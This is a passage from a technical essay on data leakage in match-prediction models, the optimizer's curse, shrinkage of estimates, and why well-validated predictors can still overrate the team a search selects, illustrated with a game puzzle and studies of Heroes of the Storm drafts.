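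The safe order is to divide the matches before mirroring them. Even then, mirroring the validation set does not make its score more precise. If the model treats both sides alike, 13,107 matches give 26,214 rows but only 13,107 separate results. For an accuracy of 70%, an analyst who counts the rows would report a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, when the correct figure is 0.40.

### How common leakage is in research

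Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews that found errors in 329 papers using machine learning, across 17 fields. By mid-2024, according to Roth, their continuing survey listed 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts of known cases do not show what share of all papers have the problem, because the reviews were not a random sample of research.

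Kapoor and Narayanan's closer study of one field shows how much leakage can change a conclusion. Their 2021 paper *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an earlier draft of this work, examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had published their full code and data. Four claimed that more complex methods, such as boosted trees, beat logistic regression, and those were the only four in which Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage.

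In one paper, over 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and the researchers had filled them in with a procedure that used the training and test data together, including the test outcomes. Two other papers reused data filled in by the same researchers. The fourth paper included columns with other datasets' records of civil wars, which is much like predicting a match from another website's record of the result.

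After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers. In the fourth, the lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.015. In the paper with the extra columns, no corrected model beat simply predicting that each country would repeat its previous year's outcome. None of the errors was visible in the papers' text, and Kapoor and Narayanan found them only by reading the code.

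Some leaks do little harm. Roth found that scaling columns using the whole dataset, a mistake textbooks often warn about, made practically no difference to the AUC. An analyst with limited time should look first for columns that contain the result and for copies of the same match.

### A procedure for dividing a match history

Sugiura (2026), in *Leakage-aware pre-event machine learning evaluation for horse-race prediction under temporal validation*, offers a good model. He trained on Japanese races from 2015 to 2022, validated on 2023 and 2024, and tested on 4,556 races from January 2025 to May 2026. He also sorted every column by whether a forecaster would have it once the entries were final. He left out final odds and payouts, and also the weather, because it might not be available in time. For match records, the steps could be:

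1. **Describe the forecast.** Write down when someone will make it, which teams or players it will cover and which version of the rules will apply.
2. **Check every column.** Remove anything that a forecaster would not have at that moment, and anything doubtful. Recalculate ratings from earlier matches only.
3. **Group related records.** Give all games in a series the same label, along with any duplicates or mirrored copies.
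4. **Divide the groups.** For future matches, train on the oldest, validate on the next and test on the newest. If the forecast will cover a new version of the game, put the cut-off at an update. If it will cover new teams, hold out some teams entirely. Use a random split of the groups only if the forecast concerns the same period and players.
5. **Prepare the data after dividing it.** Fill in missing values using the training set alone, and add mirrored copies only now.
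6. **Compare scores.** Try a simple rule, such as backing whichever team won the last meeting, and score a random split as well. If the random split looks much better, search for leakage or a change over time before trusting either score.
7. **Use the test set once.** If the predictor will be refitted every week in use, refit it every week in the test too.

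## Why does the team with the highest prediction fall short of it?

An analyst can follow every step of that procedure and still overstate the recommended team's chances, because searching for the highest-rated team adds a bias. When a predictor rates thousands of teams with some error in each rating, the top of the list fills up with teams whose ratings are too high by chance. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate should on average be worth less than that estimate.

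The shortfall is the chosen team's predicted value minus its true value. For Peterson's team it was 75.5% − 62.05%, or about 13 points. Regret, by contrast, is the true value of the best available team minus that of the chosen one. If the chosen team is the best available, there is no regret, however exaggerated its forecast was. Choosing a mediocre team with an accurate forecast produces no shortfall but may produce a lot of regret.

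### Why choosing creates a bias

Suppose three teams would each win exactly 50% of their games against some opponent, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For any team chosen in advance, the prediction is right on average. But the highest of the three predictions averages 54.2%, which is 0.85 standard deviations too high. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints a passage in which Smith and Winkler use this example with true values of zero and a standard deviation of one.

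The general proof takes only a few lines. Let μ<sub>i</sub> be the true value of candidate i and V<sub>i</sub> its predicted value. "Unbiased" means that if the analyst could collect fresh match records and refit the predictor many times, the predictions for candidate i would average μ<sub>i</sub>. Call the candidate with the highest prediction c and the one with the highest true value b. The shortfall can be split into three parts:

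V<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>c</sub> = (V<sub>c</sub> − V<sub>b</sub>) + (V<sub>b</sub> − μ<sub>b</sub>) + (μ<sub>b</sub> − μ<sub>c</sub>).

- The first part is never negative, because c has the highest prediction.
- The second part averages zero. The identity of b depends only on the true values, so b is a candidate named in advance, and its prediction is unbiased.
- The third part is never negative, because b is truly the best.

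The average shortfall therefore cannot be negative. It is zero only if the best team always receives the highest prediction, which is unrealistic with thousands of teams and noisy data. Ben-Haim's proof uses the same steps and doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large.

The third part is the regret. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, combine the first two into a single quantity, the chosen option's estimate minus the true value of the best option, and so get the identity

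shortfall = (V<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>b</sub>) + regret.

If the predictions are unbiased, the bracket is at least zero on average, so the expected regret is at most the expected shortfall. An analyst who expects the recommended team to fall short of its prediction by about 4 points on average should therefore expect to lose at most about 4 points on average by choosing it over the team that is actually best.

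### How large the effect can be

The effect grows with the number of candidates and with the size of the errors. The largest of n independent errors is below x only if all n of them are. For normal errors with a standard deviation of one, the chance of that is Φ(x)<sup>n</sup>, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. As *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) explains, the average of the largest error is then an integral,

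n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)<sup>n−1</sup> dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. A computer can evaluate this easily, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results up to n = 200. For a different standard deviation, multiply by it. The last row of this table has as many candidates as the puzzle has teams:

| Equally good candidates | Expected shortfall, in standard deviations | Expected shortfall if errors have a standard deviation of 5 points |
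|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 points |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 19.3 points |
| 11,628 | 3.89 | 19.4 points |

The shortfall grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 10,000 multiplies it by only two and a half, so an analyst who leaves out half of the teams reduces it very little.

The same arithmetic applies to choosing between versions of a model, but the effect there was small because the errors were smaller. A validation score based on 13,107 games has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good versions looks about 1.3 points too good. The prediction for a single team facing a single opponent isn't averaged over many games. If it is typically off by 5 points, the highest-rated of 1,000 equally good teams looks 16 points too good.

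These figures are for a bad case, in which all the errors are independent and all the candidates are equally good. Neither is true of real teams.

The expected shortfall depends on how the errors in the estimates are correlated. Smith and Winkler considered two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If that amount is 5 points and the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the expected shortfall is 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 points. If the errors always match, the chosen option's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the expected shortfall is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high and gets chosen, so the shortfall is always 5 points.

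An error that affects every team equally can make all the forecasts wrong, but it doesn't change their ranking. If the errors are normal with the same standard deviation, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the figures in the table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves them.

Teams have correlated errors because they share characters. If the predictor overrates Arch-Alligator against this opponent, it probably overrates every team that includes it. For a rough estimate of how much this correlation reduces the shortfall, suppose that all 19 characters are equally good and a team's error is the sum of five independent character errors. If each has a standard deviation of 2.24 points, the team's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The search then picks the five most overrated characters. On average their errors are 1.84, 1.38, 1.10, 0.89 and 0.71 standard deviations,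 which add up to 13.2 points. That is about a third less than the 19.4 points expected if the teams' errors were independent, but still a large shortfall.

If one team is far better than the rest, moderate errors will rarely push another team above it, and its prediction is unbiased. Smith and Winkler illustrated this in 2006 with three options whose true values are equally spaced. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures after a reader, Tim Nieman, pointed out a problem. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, for example, the expected shortfall is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first printed.

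They blamed an error in their simulation without describing it. A direct calculation reproduces the old figures to within about 0.01 if one subtracts the true value of the best option where one should subtract that of the chosen option. The old figures therefore seem to be the bracket in Berman and colleagues' identity, with the regret left out. If so, the old figures are still useful, because the corrected figure minus the old one is the expected regret:

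| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Expected shortfall | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 78% | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

All values except the chance are in standard deviations of the error. The shortfall falls steadily as the gaps between teams grow. Regret is zero when the teams are equal, because every choice is equally good, and it is largest when the gaps are a little smaller than the typical error. When teams are closely matched, the forecast for the top-rated team can therefore be badly inflated even though choosing that team sacrifices almost no wins.

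### Shrinking the predictions

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst would have expected before seeing it. This earlier expectation is called a prior, and the combined figure is the posterior mean. Suppose that the true values of the candidates are normally distributed around an average m with a standard deviation of σ<sub>μ</sub>, and that the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of σ<sub>V</sub>. The posterior mean of candidate i is then

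αV<sub>i</sub> + (1 − α)m, where α = σ<sub>μ</sub>² ÷ (σ<sub>μ</sub>² + σ<sub>V</sub>²).

This is called shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the average. The factor α is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences. If α is 0.85, 15% of the variation is error, and on average 15% of any team's lead over the average is also error.

Take teams whose true win rates against some opponent have a standard deviation of 12 points, and a predictor whose errors have one of 5 points. Then

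α = 144 ÷ (144 + 25) = 0.85.

If a team is predicted to be 25 percentage points above average, the analyst should expect it to be about 21 points above. With an average of 45%, the forecast should be about 66%, not 70%.

An unbiased prediction can still need correcting, because "unbiased" has two meanings, which Neyman (2023) separates in *How much do you believe your results*. In one, the predictions for teams that are truly 25 points above average have an average of 25. In the other, the teams predicted at 25 truly average 25. Raw estimates can be unbiased in the first sense but not the second, because more teams are near the average than far from it. A team predicted at 25 could be truly 20 points above average with 5 points of good luck, or truly 30 with 5 points of bad luck. In this example, teams at 20 are between five and six times as common as teams at 30, so good luck is much more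 likely.

The analyst needs the second sense, because the analyst knows the predictions when choosing but not the true values. Posterior means are unbiased in this sense by definition, since a team's posterior mean is its expected true value given all the predictions. The predictions also determine which team is chosen, so the chosen team's expected true value is its posterior mean. This holds for every possible set of predictions, so the average shortfall is zero. It would also be zero under any other rule for choosing from the same predictions, including taking the third team on the list.

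By the argument about posterior means, the highest adjusted estimate is not biased by being selected, as long as the prior and the error sizes are right. If they are wrong, some bias remains. One commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser's 2011 introduction to the subject, had objected that the adjustment only produces a new batch of estimates, which must suffer from the same problem.

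A calibrated predictor is unbiased in the second sense, on average over the games used to check it. That is why Peterson could reasonably think 75.5% was a little low and suggest 78%. Among his validation games, teams with high predictions had won slightly more often than predicted. But he had checked the predictor on ordinary recorded games, not on games played by a line-up that had won a search through 11,628 against one opponent.

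### When the choice suffers as well

If every prediction has the same error size and the same prior, shrinkage doesn't change the rankings. It multiplies every team's lead over the average by the same factor, so the top team stays on top with a lower forecast. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, makes this point about a related problem. A planner chooses between two options in each of many possible situations, then adds up the expected benefits. The total is too optimistic because it uses the apparent values of the options that looked good, but Gelman writes that the curse is "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions".

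Berman and colleagues found much the same in simulated experiments with equal-sized groups. Several corrections improved the estimate of the winner's value, but they recommend picking the group with the highest raw average to keep regret low. One popular correction is to choose the winner with half of the data and estimate its value with the other half. This removes the bias from the estimate but makes the choice worse, because it uses only half of the data.

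Choosing the team with the highest prediction can be a good decision and still turn out badly when the data are poor. Suppose there are 30 teams, whose true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest prediction will on average be 46 points above the mean, but that team's true win rate will be only 9 points above it. If better data cut the standard deviation of the errors to 5 points, the highest prediction will on average be only 23 points above the mean, but that team's true win rate will be 18 points above it. An analyst who preferred the predictor with the higher top prediction would therefore choose the less accurate one.

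Unequal errors do more harm because they can put the wrong team at the top. Another commenter under Muehlhauser's post gave an example with boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of its contents and the estimate's possible error. One box is marked 50 and has no error. Nine others have errors of up to 19 coins either way, and their marks are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Choosing the highest mark means taking the box marked 60. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine, so the shortfall is 15 coins and the regret, compared with the box marked 50, is 5. All five of the uncertain boxes marked above 50 hold fewer coins than the reliable one.

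For teams, the equivalent of an uncertain box is a line-up of characters that people rarely play. Take the 30 teams again, with true win rates spread by 10 points. Now suppose that 15 of them are familiar, with prediction errors of 5 points, and the other 15 are unfamiliar, with errors of 20 points. Neither group is better than the other on average. The shrinkage factor is 0.8 for the familiar teams and 0.2 for the unfamiliar ones. The truly best of the 30 is on average 20.4 points above the overall average. These are the expected results of three ways to choose, in points above that average:

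| Rule | Predicted value | True value | Shortfall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw prediction | 39.2 | 8.9 | 30.3 | 11.5 |
| Highest raw prediction among familiar teams | 19.4 | 15.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Highest prediction after shrinkage | 15.7 | 15.7 | 0 | 4.8 |

The team with the highest raw prediction is an unfamiliar one 93% of the time. Ignoring the 15 unfamiliar teams would give a much better result, even though the best team is among them half of the time. After shrinkage, the team with the highest prediction is a familiar one 93% of the time. Choosing by the shrunken prediction does slightly better than ignoring the unfamiliar teams because it still picks one when its prediction remains the highest.

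The same thing happens in hiring. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which compares biases in many kinds of decision, describes employers who accept everyone above a fixed raw score. They accept too many applicants from the group with noisier scores, and those applicants are worse on average than the others they accept. An employer who allows for the noise accepts fewer from that group.

Lowering every prediction by the same amount would not fix this. If the analyst subtracted 30 points from each one, the forecast for the top team would be about right on average, but the same team would still rank first, and the forecasts for nearly all the others would be far too low.

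### The winner's curse and regression to the mean

In an auction, several bidders each estimate the value of one object, and the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win and pay too much, which is called the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* gives figures from a review of the research. In a 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million. The winners could have had the leases for far less, though that doesn't prove they lost money. Classroom auctions give clearer evidence because the experimenter knows the true value. When students bid for a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In another comparison, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

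The winner's curse and the optimiser's curse share the same mathematics of the largest error, but differ in who holds the estimates. If six clubs bid for one player, the club that signs him faces the winner's curse. Each bidder sees only its own estimate and has to work out what winning would imply about the others. Bidding less also changes the price and the chance of winning, so the right correction depends on how the rivals behave. A club that scouts 60 players and signs the one it rates highest faces the optimiser's curse. Like an analyst ranking teams, it has all the estimates and no rivals, so it can correct them by statistics alone.

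Regression to the mean is more general and doesn't involve a decision. Whenever a measurement contains luck, cases with extreme measurements tend to be less extreme when measured again. It works in both directions, so the teams at the bottom of Peterson's list are probably a little better than their predictions. People promoted for an outstanding year tend to do less well the next year, and they would even if their employer had promoted nobody.

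In the model with a normal prior, the optimiser's curse is regression to the mean for someone who always picks the highest prediction. The two can still imply opposite corrections in a single case. If an analyst compares only two teams and both have below-average predictions, regression suggests that the team with the higher prediction is stronger than predicted. The curse is an average over many decisions, and in most of them the highest prediction is above average. Smith and Winkler's result also holds for any fixed set of true values, so it doesn't require a population of teams with a mean to regress to.

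### Where the prior comes from

Shrinkage requires the analyst to know how widely the true values are spread and how large the errors are, but nobody ever observes either. Ben-Haim raises this as the main problem with the Bayesian solution, and one of Muehlhauser's readers objected to the solution for the same reason.

The predictions themselves give some information about the spread of the true values. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the predictions (the square of their standard deviation) is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. Berman and colleagues therefore estimate the prior from the data by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the estimates. They warn that the result is unreliable when there are only a few options. The method can also lower the estimate too much for an option that really is far better than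 the rest.

With 11,628 teams, the number of options is not the difficulty. The analyst can measure the spread of the predictions very precisely but has to judge the size of the errors. Suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of 13 points. Here is what each assumption about the errors implies for a team predicted to be 25 points above average:

| Assumed error | Implied spread of true values | Shrinkage factor | Expected true lead |
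|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13.0 points | 1.00 | 25.0 points |
| 3 points | 12.6 points | 0.95 | 23.7 points |
| 5 points | 12.0 points | 0.85 | 21.3 points |
| 8 points | 10.2 points | 0.62 | 15.5 points |
| 10 points | 8.3 points | 0.41 | 10.2 points |

The size of the correction is uncertain, as the objection says, and the range here is wide. But an analyst who reports the raw prediction to avoid making an assumption has in effect chosen the assumption in the first row, the only one that is certainly wrong.

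The choice of team can be less sensitive to the prior's assumed spread than the forecast is, and it doesn't depend on that spread when every team's prediction is equally noisy. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar teams, the best familiar team typically has a prediction 19.4 points above average and the best unfamiliar one 38.8 points. An analyst would prefer the familiar team under any assumed spread below about 18.7 points. The true spread was 10 points, so a rough guess would have been good enough to choose between them.

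The average to shrink towards depends on which teams count as comparable. If teams with Arch-Alligator are known to do better than others, the prediction for a team that includes it should shrink towards their average rather than the average of all teams. The formula also assumes raw, unbiased estimates. Methods such as boosted trees usually include regularisation, which limits fitting to keep a model simple and stable but introduces some bias. This already pulls many predictions towards the average, so applying the full formula as well could correct for the same luck twice.

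Ben-Haim prefers a method that needs no prior. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the option whose estimate could be furthest off, relative to its typical error, without the result falling below that minimum. Suppose a familiar team has a predicted win rate of 69% with a typical error of 5 points, and an unfamiliar one has 89% with a typical error of 20. If the employers need at least 55%, the familiar team has a margin of 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8 typical errors and the unfamiliar one 34 ÷ 20 = 1.7, so the familiar team is the safer choice. If they need 65%, the margins are 0.8 and 1.2, so the unfamiliar team is safer. The minimum partly replaces the prior, though employers may find it easier to specify.

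Both methods still need a typical error for each team, which a held-out score, being an average, does not provide.

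## Why does an accurate model not protect the search?

A held-out score is an average over matches that people happened to play, so it can be good even when the few predictions at the top of the list have large errors.

### An error that validation cannot see

Suppose a predictor is exactly right about every team in the puzzle except 12, which it overrates by 30 percentage points against any opponent. If all teams are equally common, one of the 12 appears in about 2 × 12 ÷ 11,628 = 0.2% of games. When a side's true chance is q and the predictor gives it p, the expected squared error is

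q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is luck, which no predictor can remove. The second is 0.3² = 0.09 in a game with an overrated team and zero in the others. The fault therefore adds about 0.09 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0002 to a mean squared error that would be near 0.2 without it.

A validation set of 13,107 games would include about 27 with one of these teams. The standard error of the mean squared error on that set would be about 0.0016, more than eight times the fault's effect on it. A calibration check would probably miss the fault too. Even if all 27 games fell into one band of 1,000, they would move that band's observed share of wins by only 0.8 percentage points, and luck typically moves it by more.

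If true win rates against the opponent average 45% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the team the search rates highest is one of the 12 about 89% of the time. When it is, its predicted chance of winning is typically about 92%, but its true chance is about 62%. The best available team would win about 84% of its games.

A predictor can score well overall and still be very wrong about one team. If the mean squared error is ε above the lowest possible value, and a team appears in a share w of the games, the predictor's typical error in that team's games can be as large as √(ε ÷ w). For an average team in the puzzle, w is 2 ÷ 11,628. With ε = 0.0002, the limit is 108 percentage points, which is no limit at all because a probability can't be wrong by more than 100.

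The held-out score only loosely determines which team Peterson's model recommends. Under *D&D.Sci 4th Edition*, simon reported running the same code after swapping the sides in every record. The team he got shares only two characters with Peterson's. The swap changes only the labels, so the two models should have nearly the same held-out score. Training for 1,000 steps instead of 350 also moved Peterson's team down to fourth. Some of these changes are harmless, because the top few teams had very similar predictions.

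### Why a second model can repeat the error

If chance results were the only source of error, an analyst could remove the bias by using a model fitted to half of the records to choose a team and a model fitted to the other half to evaluate that team. This is called sample splitting.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show why this can fail. The second model's prediction for the chosen candidate c can be written as

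μ<sub>c</sub> + B<sub>c</sub> + N<sub>c</sub>,

where μ<sub>c</sub> is the true value, B<sub>c</sub> is the error that the method would make on average over many datasets, and N<sub>c</sub> is the part due to chance. N<sub>c</sub> averages zero, so the expected shortfall is the average of B<sub>c</sub>. If the analyst fits both models in the same way, B<sub>c</sub> is the same in each, and the first model tends to choose a candidate for which it is large.

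Bastani and colleagues drew four common defences of a model's forecast for its own recommendation from a survey of published research: that the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, that past choices were random, that the model family contains the truth, and that the analyst used sample splitting. Two constructed examples show that these defences are not enough.

### A straight line fitted to a peak

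Let t be how hard a team trains before a match, from 0 to 1. The team's performance rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = t<sub>0</sub>, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. Past teams chose t uniformly at random, and the analyst has unlimited, noise-free records.

The analyst fits a line through the origin, βt. Writing f(t) for the true performance, least squares gives

β = E[t f(t)] ÷ E[t²] = ((1 + t<sub>0</sub>) ÷ 6) ÷ (1 ÷ 3) = (1 + t<sub>0</sub>) ÷ 2.

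The line slopes upwards, so the search selects t = 1, where the true performance is zero. If the true performance peaks at t = 0.99, the line's prediction at t = 1 is 99.5% of that peak. If the analyst also fits an intercept, the prediction is still 99% of the peak.

The mean squared error is (1 − t<sub>0</sub>)(3 + t<sub>0</sub>) ÷ 12, so moving the peak closer to the end makes the model more accurate and the shortfall larger:

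| Position of the peak | Mean squared error | Prediction at the recommended point | True value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0325 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0033 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.9995 | 0 |

With the peak at 0.99, the model accounts for 96% of the variation in performance. The past choices were random, so that safeguard is in place. With unlimited records, sample splitting has no effect because both halves give the same line, and more data can't help.

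The calibration defence is less secure here than Bastani and colleagues suggest. They count the model as calibrated because it is so accurate. In the top tenth of the prediction scale, the average prediction is 0.948 and the average performance is 0.909, a gap an analyst might accept. But among predictions above 0.99, average performance is only 0.25, so a fine enough check would expose the fault. The fault would be harder to find among thousands of teams, where many accurate high predictions could fall in the same band as the bad ones.

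The example needs a misspecified model, meaning one that can't match how outcomes really arise, however it is fitted. Here the model is a straight line, so it can't bend at the peak. Its large errors must also fall in a small part of the records that includes the option with the highest prediction.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden collapse after 99% of the range may seem contrived, but a model with many inputs has many more places for such errors. The puzzle's hidden rules contain a similar trap. They divide 18 of the 19 characters equally among Fire, Water and Earth. Fire beats Earth, Earth beats Water, and Water beats Fire. A match is a series of one-on-one fights between randomly drawn characters, and the winner of each fight stays on until it loses.

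A team of five Fire characters always loses to a team of four Earth characters and one Water character, because no Fire character can beat the Water one. But the Fire team wins 20 of the 25 possible pairings, so a model that adds up pairings would rate it highly. Only 18 of the 11,628 teams draw all five characters from one element, so a model could rate all of them wrongly with little effect on its score.

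### A penalty that divides an effect wrongly

Boosted trees could learn the rule about one-element teams, given enough games, so misspecification is less of a worry for them. But they still need regularisation, which can cause a shortfall even when the model family contains the truth, as the second construction shows.

Bastani and colleagues describe it with refugees and two cities, but the same algebra works for players and two characters. Let x be a player's skill relative to the average, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The player's result is bx plus noise, whichever character they use. Let t be 1 for a common character and 0 for a rare one, which players received by lot in a small share r of past games. The model is

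predicted result = β<sub>1</sub>t + β<sub>2</sub>x + β<sub>3</sub>tx.

The last term allows skill to matter more with the common character. In truth, β<sub>2</sub> = b and the other two coefficients are zero, so all ways of assigning characters are equally good.

When r is tiny, tx equals x in almost every record. The records are enough to establish that β<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>3</sub> is close to b, but contain little information about how to divide b between the two coefficients. Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty, λ(β<sub>1</sub>² + β<sub>2</sub>² + β<sub>3</sub>²), where λ sets the penalty's strength. An equal division gives the smallest sum of squares, since (b/2)² + (b/2)² is half of the b² that results from putting all of b on one coefficient. The fit therefore puts about b/2 on each.

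For the rare character, the model now predicts bx/2 when the true value is bx. The prediction is too high for below-average players, whose x is negative, so the search gives them the rare character and everyone else the common one. The predicted average gain is b ÷ (2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero.

The next table shows how the result depends on r. It assumes unlimited records, b = 1, λ = 0.02 and noise with a variance of one, so a perfect model would have a mean squared error of 1:

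| Share of games with the rare character | Fitted β<sub>3</sub> (truth is 0) | Added mean squared error | Predicted gain (truth is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.0003 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.0017 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.0021 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.0007 | 0.01 |

The most accurate model in the table has the largest false gain. When the rare character appears in 0.1% of games, the predictions are nearly right in the other 99.9%, so the model looks accurate and calibrated. Random assignment doesn't help because it produces few records of the rare character. A second model fitted to separate records has the same penalty, so it divides the effect in the same way and appears to confirm the false gain.

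This example depends on the penalty being large compared with the rare character's share of games. In Bastani and colleagues' formal proof, that share shrinks as the records accumulate, and the penalty is always at least 64 times the share. They acknowledge that the bias disappears in the long run when the model family contains the true model.

The penalty is also too strong for this effect. When the noise has a variance of one, ridge regression on n records gives the same answer as a prior under which coefficients are typically about 1 ÷ √(nλ) in size. With 10,000 records and λ = 0.02, that is 0.07, but the true β<sub>2</sub> is 1. A penalty of 0.0001 would suit coefficients of about 1 and would cut the predicted gain from 0.19 to 0.03. The shrinkage recommended earlier for team forecasts also works only if the prior is about right. An analyst could not rely on validation to find the better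 penalty, because the two models' errors would differ by only a few ten-thousandths.

Boosted trees do not divide coefficients this way, but limits on the size of each tree also make it harder to learn what is special about a rare combination. Bastani and colleagues therefore expect such models may have the same problem.

### Are predictions worse for rare teams?

Both constructions put the error where records are scarce. The best evidence on whether real predictors do the same comes from *Heroes of the Storm*, a game in which teams of five draft from 90 characters. Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Beyond the Data*, fitted a predictor to 1.94 million ranked matches and used a search to draft teams with high predictions. In 63% of the search's teams, at least one set of three characters had appeared together fewer than 25 times in the training data, compared with about 5%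 of human teams.

The predictor was no less reliable for rare human teams than for common ones. Its rating of a team includes extra value for the combination of characters, beyond the sum of their individual strengths. In 260,539 later matches, rare teams showed 92% of the extra value predicted for them and common teams showed 87%, a difference within the range of chance. The main error found was in the tenth of human teams with the most predicted extra value, which the predictor overrated by about 1.45 percentage points, whether or not they were rare.

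This is good evidence against assuming that a rare team must be badly overrated, but it is still an average, this time over rare teams that people chose to play. The search kept drafting the same few combinations of characters. One set of three, seen together only 13 times in 3.73 million training teams, was in 22% of all the teams the search drafted. A large error for that set would barely affect the average for rare teams.

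### When better players prefer a character

Even a perfectly accurate forecast of recorded matches can give bad advice, because people choose their own characters. Suppose half of all players are strong and win 58% of their games, and the other half win 42%. A certain character has no effect on the result, but strong players use it in 30% of their games and weak players in 10%. Its win rate is

(0.3 × 58% + 0.1 × 42%) ÷ 0.4 = 54%,

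compared with 49% for players who choose something else. This is confounding: the character's win rate reflects who uses it as well as what it does.

For a predictor whose only input is the characters, 54% is the right forecast for a recorded game. Held-out games have the same pattern, so the forecast will be accurate and calibrated there, and more games will only make the 54% estimate more precise. But a team that switches to this character gains nothing, because its players stay the same. A search increases the error by putting several such characters in one team. The forecast then includes the effect of several strong players that the team does not have.

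Real drafts have this problem, but the puzzle doesn't, because its rules don't include player skill. In *Drafting for the Players*, Segan, Pysher and Lipson (2026) found that experienced *Heroes of the Storm* players did about 7 points worse than the draft predicted when they used a character for the first time. Players usually avoid characters they haven't used before, so a predictor that ignores the players can still forecast ordinary matches well.

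Nothing steers a search that uses such a predictor away from giving players characters they have never played. In real line-ups, the search gave 18.5% of players such a character, compared with 2.3% when the same rule assigned the characters that people had picked. Models given only the characters predicted that the search's teams had a 63.4% chance of beating the teams people had drafted.

The players' later results did not support that figure. The researchers compared how the same players later did with the characters each draft gave them against the predictions of a character-only model. By this measure, the search's picks were 1.6 points per player worse than the players' own, with a 95% interval from 3.9 points worse to 0.7 better. The measure covers only people who later chose those characters themselves, so it may understate the harm of giving someone an unfamiliar character.

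Comparing teams that happened to follow a recommendation with teams that did not can also mislead. In 20,000 real games, teams whose pick matched the choice of a search that did take players into account won 0.82 percentage points more often than otherwise expected. After a further adjustment for the predicted skill difference between the teams, matching was associated with winning 0.88 percentage points less often. Neither figure measures the effect of following the recommendation, and the skill adjustment may remove a real benefit along with the confounding, because giving players characters they are good at is part of what the search is meant to do.

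### When the usual opponents are different

A character's win rate also depends on the opponents it faced. In the puzzle's records, Water characters were more common than average and Earth characters less common. Fire loses to Water and beats Earth, so Fire characters looked weaker than they were.

Suppose that 40% of opposing characters are Water, 33% Fire and 27% Earth, and that fights within an element are even. These shares are invented, but the five opponents in the puzzle really are three Earth characters, one Fire and one Water. Here is how often each element would win a single fight if nothing else mattered:

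| Element | Against the usual mix | Against the five opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 43.5% | 70% |
| Water | 53% | 30% |
| Earth | 53.5% | 50% |

Fire goes from the weakest element to the strongest. The team of five Fire characters showed that a whole match is not a simple average of single fights, but overall win rates are clearly misleading about whom to pick here.

Each character also has a power level. Nullifying Nightmare is level 5 and belongs to no element, so it beats anyone of level 4 or below, loses to anyone of level 6, and has an even chance against anyone of level 5. It would win 74% of its fights if all 19 characters were equally common. The opposing five include two characters of level 6 and one of level 5, so it wins only 50% of its fights against them.

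Peterson's model could in principle learn this, because its inputs include both line-ups, but it had very few games against similar opponents. With so little data, a regularised model will tend to rate a character by its general strength, which may be why the Nightmare was in the recommended team. A misspecified model is affected more directly. Its best fit is a compromise that gives common opponents more weight, so a change in opponents' popularity can change its ranking even if the rules stay the same.

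### What unlimited data would fix

These errors would disappear with unlimited records of every pairing, randomly assigned picks and a model family that contains the true rules, so one could object that they all come from poor data or a poor model.

This is correct, and a short argument shows why. Suppose no candidate's prediction is wrong by more than e. The shortfall then cannot exceed e. If b is the truly best candidate and c the chosen one, then

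μ<sub>b</sub> ≤ V<sub>b</sub> + e ≤ V<sub>c</sub> + e ≤ μ<sub>c</sub> + 2e,

so the regret cannot exceed 2e. A search is safe if the predictor's largest error is small, and with ideal data and a correct model the largest error shrinks to zero.

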